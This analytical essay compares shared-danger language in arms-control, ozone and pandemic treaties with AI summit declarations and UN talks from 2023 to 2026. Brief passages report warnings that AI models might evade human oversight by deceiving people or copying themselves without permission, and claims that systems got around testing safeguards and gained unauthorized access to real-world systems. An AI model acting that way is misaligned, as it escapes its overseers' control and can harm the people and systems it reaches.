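For nearly fifty years European governments declared that their security was indivisible without agreeing on what followed from that. Governments that declared a shared danger in other fields sometimes achieved much more. The United States and the Soviet Union scrapped thousands of missiles, and nearly all governments stopped the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. On pandemics, governments have so far produced a treaty text, but none of them can sign it yet.

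### Nuclear war

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They added that any conflict between their countries could have catastrophic consequences, and that neither would seek military superiority.

The promise about superiority had the same fault as the no-expense rule. The leaders did not define "superiority", and Moscow saw Reagan's planned missile defence in space as an attempt to gain it. Other parts of the statement were more useful. The two men agreed to speed up their arms talks, identified an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles as common ground, and promised to settle "effective measures for verification" during the negotiations. They also accepted invitations to visit each other's countries.

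Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. They disagreed over missile defence but came close to agreement on intermediate-range missiles. *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) records a ceiling of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe, and Soviet acceptance in principle of intrusive inspections. Moscow still tied a missile agreement to the dispute over space weapons, but on 28 February 1987 it dropped that link and offered a separate agreement. The Americans tabled a draft treaty four days later. By July the Soviet Union had accepted in principle that the two sides would exchange data, watch each other destroy missiles and inspect each other's sites. In early 2022, by contrast, Moscow kept missiles tied to NATO enlargement.

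Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Its preamble refers to the "devastating consequences for all mankind" of a nuclear war (*INF Treaty Text*, 1987). The operative clauses required both countries to destroy every ground-launched ballistic and cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) explains. The two countries had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest.

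The United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They finished on time, on 1 June 1991 (Richter describes the process in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*). The Soviet Union had good reason to accept giving up more than twice as many missiles, because American missiles in West Germany could hit its territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles opposite them could not reach most of the United States.

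Inspectors could check compliance in five ways:

1. Soon after the treaty took effect, they visited the declared bases and counted what was there.
2. They watched the missiles being burned, crushed or blown up.
3. They confirmed that each base had closed.
4. They returned to former sites at short notice, up to a yearly quota.
5. They stood guard permanently outside one missile factory in each country.

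NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America* calls the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty the first use of extensive verification and data exchange in nuclear arms control. The United States created a new agency to run its side of the verification. Five West European countries that hosted American missiles also had to let in Soviet inspectors.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lapsed in 2001, ten years after the last missile was eliminated. From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating the treaty, and the dispute came to centre on the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, the treaty's lower limit. Range is about as measurable as a trigger can be, but by then neither government had the right to inspect. Longer inspection rights might have narrowed the argument,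 although inspectors had only been allowed into agreed sites. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia observed what it called a moratorium on deploying such missiles until August 2025.

Leaders continued to repeat the 1985 sentence after the treaty ended. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in Geneva in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and Russia's draft treaty of that December repeated it. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued it jointly for the first time. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and three days after that Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert.

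Strictly speaking, none of the five leaders broke the promise not to fight a nuclear war, since no one has fought one. They had also declared that nuclear weapons should serve to deter aggression and prevent war, which leaves each government free to threaten their use and call it deterrence. The 1985 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought came with a list of negotiations and a promise of verification, while the 2022 version came with restatements of existing policy and led to no new talks.

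### The ozone layer

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

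The signatories recognised in the preamble that emissions anywhere could deplete the ozone layer and so harm people's health. This is a strong claim of interdependence because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a few years, so a tonne emitted in Ohio does the same damage as a tonne emitted in Osaka.

The negotiators then turned the claim into numerical limits. They gave each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, a number showing how much ozone it destroys compared with the same mass of the most common CFCs. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes. Each country multiplies its output of every chemical by that chemical's number and adds up the results. The 1987 rules froze the total for CFCs at its 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. A government could tell from its own factory and customs records whether it was in breach.

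These cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, but the parties had also agreed to review them at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. Three panels now cover the atmosphere, the effects on health and the environment, and the available technology. Parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all parties. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, and LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes that amendments bind only the states that ratify them. By 1992 the parties had brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. The original protocol had one article on control measures, and the version in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* adds ten schedules, each for a different group of chemicals.

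The trade rules gave outsiders a reason to join. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the Protocol taking effect. The rule on exports, printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), changed how a country's consumption was calculated. Consumption was production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to non-parties could no longer be subtracted. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party would have recorded a consumption of 70 before the change and 100 after it, so it had to cut its use at home to make up for the sale. Countries that stayed out would find it harder and harder to buy the chemicals.

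The Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gave poorer countries that used little of these substances per head ten extra years to comply, but Article 10 offered only "technical assistance". China and India, which both expected to need far more refrigerators, did not join. In 1990 the parties replaced Article 10 with a financial mechanism, the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. China has since phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, by its government's count (Legal Daily (2026)).

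Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat said they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and some 25 years later over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol relies first on countries to report their own compliance, and scientists check those reports by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have been close to zero by then. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again within about two years.

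The checks still have gaps. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that factories are leaking more of several controlled gases than scientists expected, including some CFCs that companies may legally use as raw material. At Kigali the parties also discussed HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, because instruments detect much more of it than countries report. They encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on new monitoring stations in the regions that have few, mostly in the global South, or on measures against illegal trade. They agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money.

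The Protocol's success created another problem because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to limit HFCs too, using the same schedules, reports and fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission, citing the 2022 scientific assessment, estimates that the limits will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

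### Pandemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials and politicians often said that no one is safe until everyone is safe. In March 2021 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) and more than twenty national leaders used a version of the slogan to call for a pandemic treaty. By then, rich countries had bought most of the first year's vaccine supply for themselves.

The slogan was partly true, because a virus that spreads freely in one country can produce variants that reach all the others. But it was an exaggeration, because a vaccinated country was much safer than an unvaccinated one, whatever happened elsewhere. A government could therefore sincerely believe in interdependence and still serve its own people first.

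Negotiators took more than three years to write the pandemic agreement. Over five nights in April 2025 they settled most of the remaining issues, including the share of vaccines that manufacturers would set aside, and on the last day they worked for more than 24 hours (Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025)). The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, had left the talks in January. In May, 124 countries voted for the agreement and none against, with 11 abstaining, according to the People's Health Movement's *World Health Assembly 78*.

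In the preamble to the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), governments call the international spread of disease "a global threat" that needs cooperation and "solidarity with all people and countries". The same sentence reaffirms state sovereignty. Most of the operative clauses bind governments only loosely. For instance, each party must have a plan for preventing and monitoring outbreaks, but in line with its own laws, resources, circumstances and health priorities, which would make it hard to find a government in breach.

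The exception is Article 12, which the World and Japan Database (2025) reproduces in full. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they are then producing. At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and the rest of the 20 per cent would be available at affordable prices. Contracts between the manufacturers and the WHO would make this legally binding.

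In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries want the two linked because they have seen what happens otherwise. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Once a laboratory posts a virus's genetic sequence online, a company on another continent can design a vaccine without even asking for the sample, and the country that found the virus has nothing left to bargain with.

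Article 12 puts the two kinds of sharing "on an equal footing", so governments that want pathogen data fast and governments that want vaccines guaranteed can both quote it. Paragraph 8 of the OSCE's 1999 Charter also leaves its two rival clauses unranked. Unlike the OSCE states, however, the health negotiators left the details of the exchange to an annex and agreed that no one could sign the treaty until the annex was finished.

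Negotiators of the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs. In the African countries' version, each country or region would keep control of its own samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union's version would build on existing laboratories and databases, with looser conditions of access. More than 80 states, most of them developing countries, drafted standard contracts in December 2025.

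The disagreement over binding contracts seems to be about when the obligations begin and whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms. Press coverage can make it look simpler. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, writes that the EU opposes such contracts, but Buder finds legally binding contracts in both designs. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that contracts covering even the earliest research would slow it down and drive scientists to other databases. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". In September, Indonesia replied for a group of developing countries that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

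Indonesia has the stronger argument in that exchange. A company has to know before an emergency how many doses it owes, because once one begins its own government will want them all. The European worry about research is also reasonable, and the annex could address it by starting the obligations only when a company develops a product for sale.

At the September session the parties were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which was written for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries. The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 with a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty states would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

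Even then, enforcement would be light. Parties would report on their own conduct, at intervals they have not yet chosen. A committee would review the reports in a "non-punitive" way and make non-binding recommendations, and disputes would go to arbitration only if both sides agreed in writing. Only the contracts with manufacturers would be readily enforceable, which helps to explain why governments are fighting over them.

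### What the words added

In the two cases with large results, the governments that had to act had ordinary reasons to do so besides the shared danger. The table compares those reasons across the three agreements.

| Agreement | What the key governments stood to gain | What they could use instead | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each removed missiles aimed at itself or its allies | Missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover | Inspectors, until 2001 |
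| Montreal Protocol | Fewer cancers at modest cost, and continued trade | New refrigerants and propellants | Scientists sampling the air, as well as the parties' own reports |
| Pandemic Agreement | Poorer countries want vaccines, and richer ones want pathogen data | For richer countries, buying vaccines directly and using sequences already online | Mostly the parties themselves |

American officials had estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs for the United States alone. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it was looking for substitutes to sell. A government with these incentives needs little persuading that the danger is shared.

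Comparisons within each case are more informative than comparisons between cases. Leaders declared in both 1985 and 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." A treaty followed the first declaration within about two years, but after the second, one of the signatories started a war. The difference was whether the two largest powers wanted something from each other that they could count. Ozone depletion endangered China and India as much in 1988 as in 1992, but they joined the Montreal Protocol after the other parties had created the fund and the trade restrictions were in force. When the parties took on HFCs in 2016, the danger was different, but the same schedules, panels and payments worked again. In all three comparisons, the results follow the incentives and institutions much more closely than the language.

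The language may still have helped. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and the Geneva sentence plausibly gave both leaders a way to explain to their own side why they were bargaining with the enemy. This is hard to prove, since Gorbachev also badly needed to spend less on weapons. The leaders' appeal of 2021 probably helped start the pandemic talks, because fear was high and governments had no other obvious reason to start negotiating a treaty in the middle of an emergency.

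The ozone agreement is the best evidence for the shared-danger framing. Governments agreed to cuts before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and companies left to themselves would probably have waited. But by then scientists had tied the shared danger to particular chemicals and given each a number for how much ozone it could destroy, which negotiators could use directly in the limits. The INF Treaty's phrase "devastating consequences for all mankind" contained no such numbers, so its negotiators had to base theirs on the missiles.

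In the pandemic talks, the language of solidarity may even have made agreement harder. Solidarity is a reason to share pathogens at once without asking for payment, but also a reason to share vaccines, so each side can accuse the other of lacking it. In June 2026, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), published from Geneva and Brasília, expressed "one shared conviction: that the world must finish what it started". Five months later, the negotiators were still a good way from agreeing on an annex.

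Three hand-picked cases cannot settle how much shared-danger language matters. These were chosen because they are well documented and governments stated the danger clearly, and two are among the most famous successes in diplomacy. Other cases are less encouraging. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, telling the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, governments renounced such weapons "for the sake of all mankind" but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme. Governments called climate change "a common concern of humankind" in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since.

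There are also only three cases, and they differ in so many ways that almost any explanation can be made to fit the outcomes. Two countries negotiated the INF Treaty, while nearly two hundred have a say in the other agreements. Nuclear war would begin with a decision, ozone loss was a side effect of making useful products, and most pandemics begin with an animal virus that nobody chose to release. A proper test would compare every agreement whose preamble declares a common danger, including the ones that failed, with agreements on similar subjects whose preambles do not. It would still miss negotiations that never began because one government did not believe in the danger.

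## AI summit declarations and UN talks, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, governments have issued joint texts on advanced AI at four summits and at a smaller meeting called by France, and have opened separate talks at the United Nations. None of these texts is a treaty.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That May, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China had both agreed to the declaration.

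The signatories said frontier AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". A UK government press release lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as their particular concerns. The signatories also called many of the risks "inherently international in nature", which restates the interdependence claim.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it only encourages "all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate" transparency, which creates no obligation that they could breach. The governments undertook to support a network of scientific research and to meet again. Some early supporters wanted more specifics, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. However, a more specific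 text might well have lost the support of the United States or China.

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. The ministers wrote of "severe risks" instead of catastrophic ones, but they described the dangers much more precisely. They warned that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, or might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out, in time for the next summit, the thresholds at which risks would be severe unless reduced.

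Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further at Seoul. They promised to publish, before the next summit, the levels at which they would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company chose its own levels, but no government had accepted either a deadline or a requirement to stop development or deployment.

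### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Discussion of risk there was "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers relegated to a back room discussion of the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

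At Seoul, companies had promised to produce safety frameworks by the next summit, but that summit's schedule included no time to check whether they had done so. Companies instead presented their frameworks in nearby hotels, at sessions the participants had hastily arranged themselves. About a dozen of the twenty companies that eventually joined the commitment had published a framework by that spring. The governments adopted no thresholds.

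Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The signatories thanked the earlier hosts and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". An analysis carried by eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, notes that they shifted the emphasis from long-term dangers to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration.

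The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry. Britain cited its "national interest" and complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's refusal to sign could have been a defence of what Bletchley had begun. That fits the stated reason, but Britain also had an obvious interest in not breaking with a new American administration, and the refusal alone does not show which motive lay behind it.

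### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit focused on access to the technology. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already warned in Paris of the danger of leaving the global South behind. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It does not mention catastrophe, and the closest the signatories came was agreeing that it remained important to understand AI's security aspects better. They looked largely to voluntary, industry-led measures for safeguards.

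Companies also made new promises there on sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These were sensible but unrelated to the risk limits that companies had agreed to respect in 2024.

### The Paris Call

Seven months later, leaders warned of the danger again in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. The 22 leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, wrote that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

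Crossing the threshold would lead only to a meeting, a modest consequence like the short inspections that made a perception-based trigger tolerable at Stockholm in 1986. The threshold would also be measurable if someone defined the capabilities. But none of the 22 leaders came from the United States or China, whose companies are the most likely to cross it.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

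The list of signatories kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

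The copies also differ in wording. In the Dutch copy and the version on the French presidency's site, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification", the most contentious word in the sentence, so two governments that signed on the same day have published different versions of the text.

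The signatories were clear about the shared danger but more cautious in their promises. They called the risks of frontier models "inherently global", close to the Bletchley phrase, and declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. They named the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

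| Promise | Who made it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | No date, and no level of risk that would stop a model |
| Publish the results of evaluations in a standard format | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" results |
| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
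| Support outside evaluation of models | Developers | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Only operations "within their control" |
| Share warnings of serious incidents | Governments and companies | They "recognize the value" of doing it better and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
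| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | Anyone with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks |

The shutdown and whistleblower promises are the firmest. An employee who had no safe channel for raising a concern could quote the government's promise, much as dissidents in the 1970s quoted the Helsinki Final Act. A developer that could not stop its own training run would clearly be in breach. But the phrase "within their control" excludes open-weight models that other people have already downloaded. The clause on safety standards gives a company something to comply with only where a national authority has set a standard.

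The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and the text does lack deadlines and common limits. The companies' 2024 Seoul promises were stronger on both counts, with a date and a commitment to stop. Google and Meta signed those promises but not the Call. The Call goes further by placing some duties on governments, whereas the Seoul promises bound only companies.

Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave non-members a similar reason to join. A European rule like this would matter more to Google and Meta than additional signatures would, but so far Macron has only argued for the idea.

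### The United Nations

The UN track is slower and includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* traces both to the UN's 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The panel's mandate is to assess the evidence without prescribing policy, and it excludes military uses.

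In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the aim was to replace hype and fear with shared evidence, according to the United Nations in India. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, quotes the panel's June warning of "catastrophic harm" from AI, caused either by the technology itself or by people misusing it. The governments at Bletchley had drawn almost the same distinction, between unintended and deliberate harm, but the panel's warning does not commit them to any action.

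The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres opened it by saying that an experiment was being run on society "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The Bahraini newspaper GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend to forge a treaty. The meeting's main achievement may have been attendance, since Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that the roadmap already exists and governments now have to follow it.

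At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That count may include leaders who raised concerns about jobs, deepfakes or weapons but not about runaway systems.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), both say he wanted the framework finished within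 a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is very little time to negotiate an agreement. OSCE states spent nearly two years negotiating a politically binding charter that left its central dispute unresolved, and health negotiators spent more than three years on a pandemic treaty whose annex is still unfinished. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the date.

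Many governments at Bridgetown put AI capacity first. In their Call to Action they urged more investment in it in the global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and agreed that a lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could become part of a bargain, as the Multilateral Fund did when it helped bring China and India into the ozone agreement. But China and India had ozone-depleting refrigerants to give up, while few of the countries asking for computing power have a frontier model to limit.

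### How the language changed

| Text | Words on the danger | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe risks" | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | 58 countries | Refused | Signed |
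| New Delhi, 2026 | AI's security aspects | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, 2026 | "Loss of control" | 6 governments at first, 18 by Macron's later count | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The language of these texts became milder from 2023 to early 2026, though it was also more exact at Seoul, and it hardened again in autumn 2026 among a much smaller group. The Bletchley declaration is the only text in the series containing the word "catastrophic" that both the United States and China endorsed. Both countries also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention catastrophe.

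Politics partly explains the low point. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the 2025 summit and had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. Hosts also wanted to attract investment, which gave them little reason to open their summits with catastrophic risk. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Union announced a plan worth €200 billion.

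Events are a likelier cause of the recovery than the hosts' preferences, because Macron presided over both Paris texts, 21 months apart. The September call began from cases of AI systems breaking out of tests and into real networks. In Bridgetown, Guterres pointed to recent outages and cyberattacks, AI systems that surprised their own developers, and those developers' warnings. Britain's conduct also fits this explanation. It refused to sign the 2025 statement, which it called weak on security, but signed the 2026 text, much of which is about security. Its stated reason in 2025 therefore looks more sincere now than it did then.

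### Two verdicts

Defenders of the declarations credit them with a common vocabulary, safety institutes and shared science. The institutes are the best evidence for this view. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Its members have since tested the same models in parallel to see whether they get the same results, which any future verification would require.

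The network survived the political low point and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In October 2026 the British and Canadian institutes renewed their partnership, with plans for coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The signatories of the Paris Call gave the network a role in making test results comparable across countries.

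It is less clear how much of this the declarations caused. Britain had been assembling a team to test frontier models months before Bletchley and would probably have kept it anyway. The summits contributed more to the network and the International AI Safety Report, because governments agreed to them there and had to report progress at the next summit. The common vocabulary matters less, since European governments also shared the term "indivisible security" but disagreed about what it required.

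Critics say the declarations attracted signatures because they were not binding. The table partly supports this, since the two texts that both Washington and Beijing signed contain no duty that either could break. The Seoul promises fit this criticism less well, because sixteen companies accepted a deadline and a limit, and most of them produced something. But no government had agreed to check the results, and by the deadline the summit's focus had shifted to investment.

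The critics' explanation is also incomplete. The 2025 statement was not binding, yet the United States refused to sign it. The Paris Call has no means of enforcement, yet Google, Meta and both leading AI powers did not join. The United States even voted against a panel that can only write reports. Governments evidently care about the policy direction a text supports as well as what it requires, so weakening a declaration will not always bring in the country that matters.

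Britain will be able to test this in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. According to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda and that Britain would work on international standards for it.

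## How China and the United States use the language of shared AI risk

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although their companies build most frontier AI. Even so, both governments have described some AI risks as shared, and in 2026 they resumed talks about them. China came to those talks with its own doctrine of indivisible security.

### China's version of indivisible security

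In late January 2022, while Lavrov was asking 37 governments how they understood the no-expense rule, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the US secretary of state that no country should gain security at others' expense. On 21 April, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Xi Jinping proposed a Global Security Initiative at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China. He asked governments to uphold indivisible security and oppose any country that made itself safer by making others less safe.

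Xi's list includes the no-expense rule but no freedom-of-alliance clause. He asked countries to respect one another's development paths and social systems, which does not cover their choice of alliances. He opposed the free use of unilateral sanctions and "bloc confrontation", a phrase Chinese officials use mostly about American alliances. Unlike the OSCE governments, Xi did not need anyone else to sign his list, so he could leave out the clause he disliked. His version is close to Moscow's reading of the 1999 Charter.

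The Chinese foreign ministry widened the principle in a concept paper of February 2023. It called humanity "an indivisible security community" and said that traditional security is inseparable from non-traditional security, which covers non-military threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks. It also said that security is inseparable from development, the link that matters most for AI. If so, denying a country advanced chips harms its security as well as its economy, and the rule against strengthening one's own security at the expense of others covers export controls as much as missiles. The paper lists AI governance as an area for cooperation but does not make this argument explicitly.

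Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its security language comes from the opening commitment of the Global Security Initiative, to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". This language is related to indivisible security, but it makes the interdependence claim in a softer form and omits the rule against gaining at others' expense. Instead of that rule, Beijing made specific objections to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and to monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also asked for a UN institution to govern AI, for tests graded by level of risk, and for AI to remain under human control.

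The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before. The timing was a coincidence, since China had planned the forum where Xi spoke long in advance, but the clause on supply chains was obviously aimed at U.S. export controls.

### What Beijing attaches to shared risk

Chinese statements since then have often made the same argument, that AI endangers everyone, so countries must cooperate, and therefore no country may shut others out. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained about the shortage of chips and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

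Xi spoke at the same conference in July 2026, asking the world to guide AI with "human wisdom and international consensus". In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a feature in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) set that remark beside a long account of Chinese patents, factories and chips. They presented strength at home as the foundation of governance, and quoted the founder of the chip designer Moore Threads, who said that computing power concerns "strategic initiative" as well as technology. At the conference, China also agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South (Asia Times, 2026).

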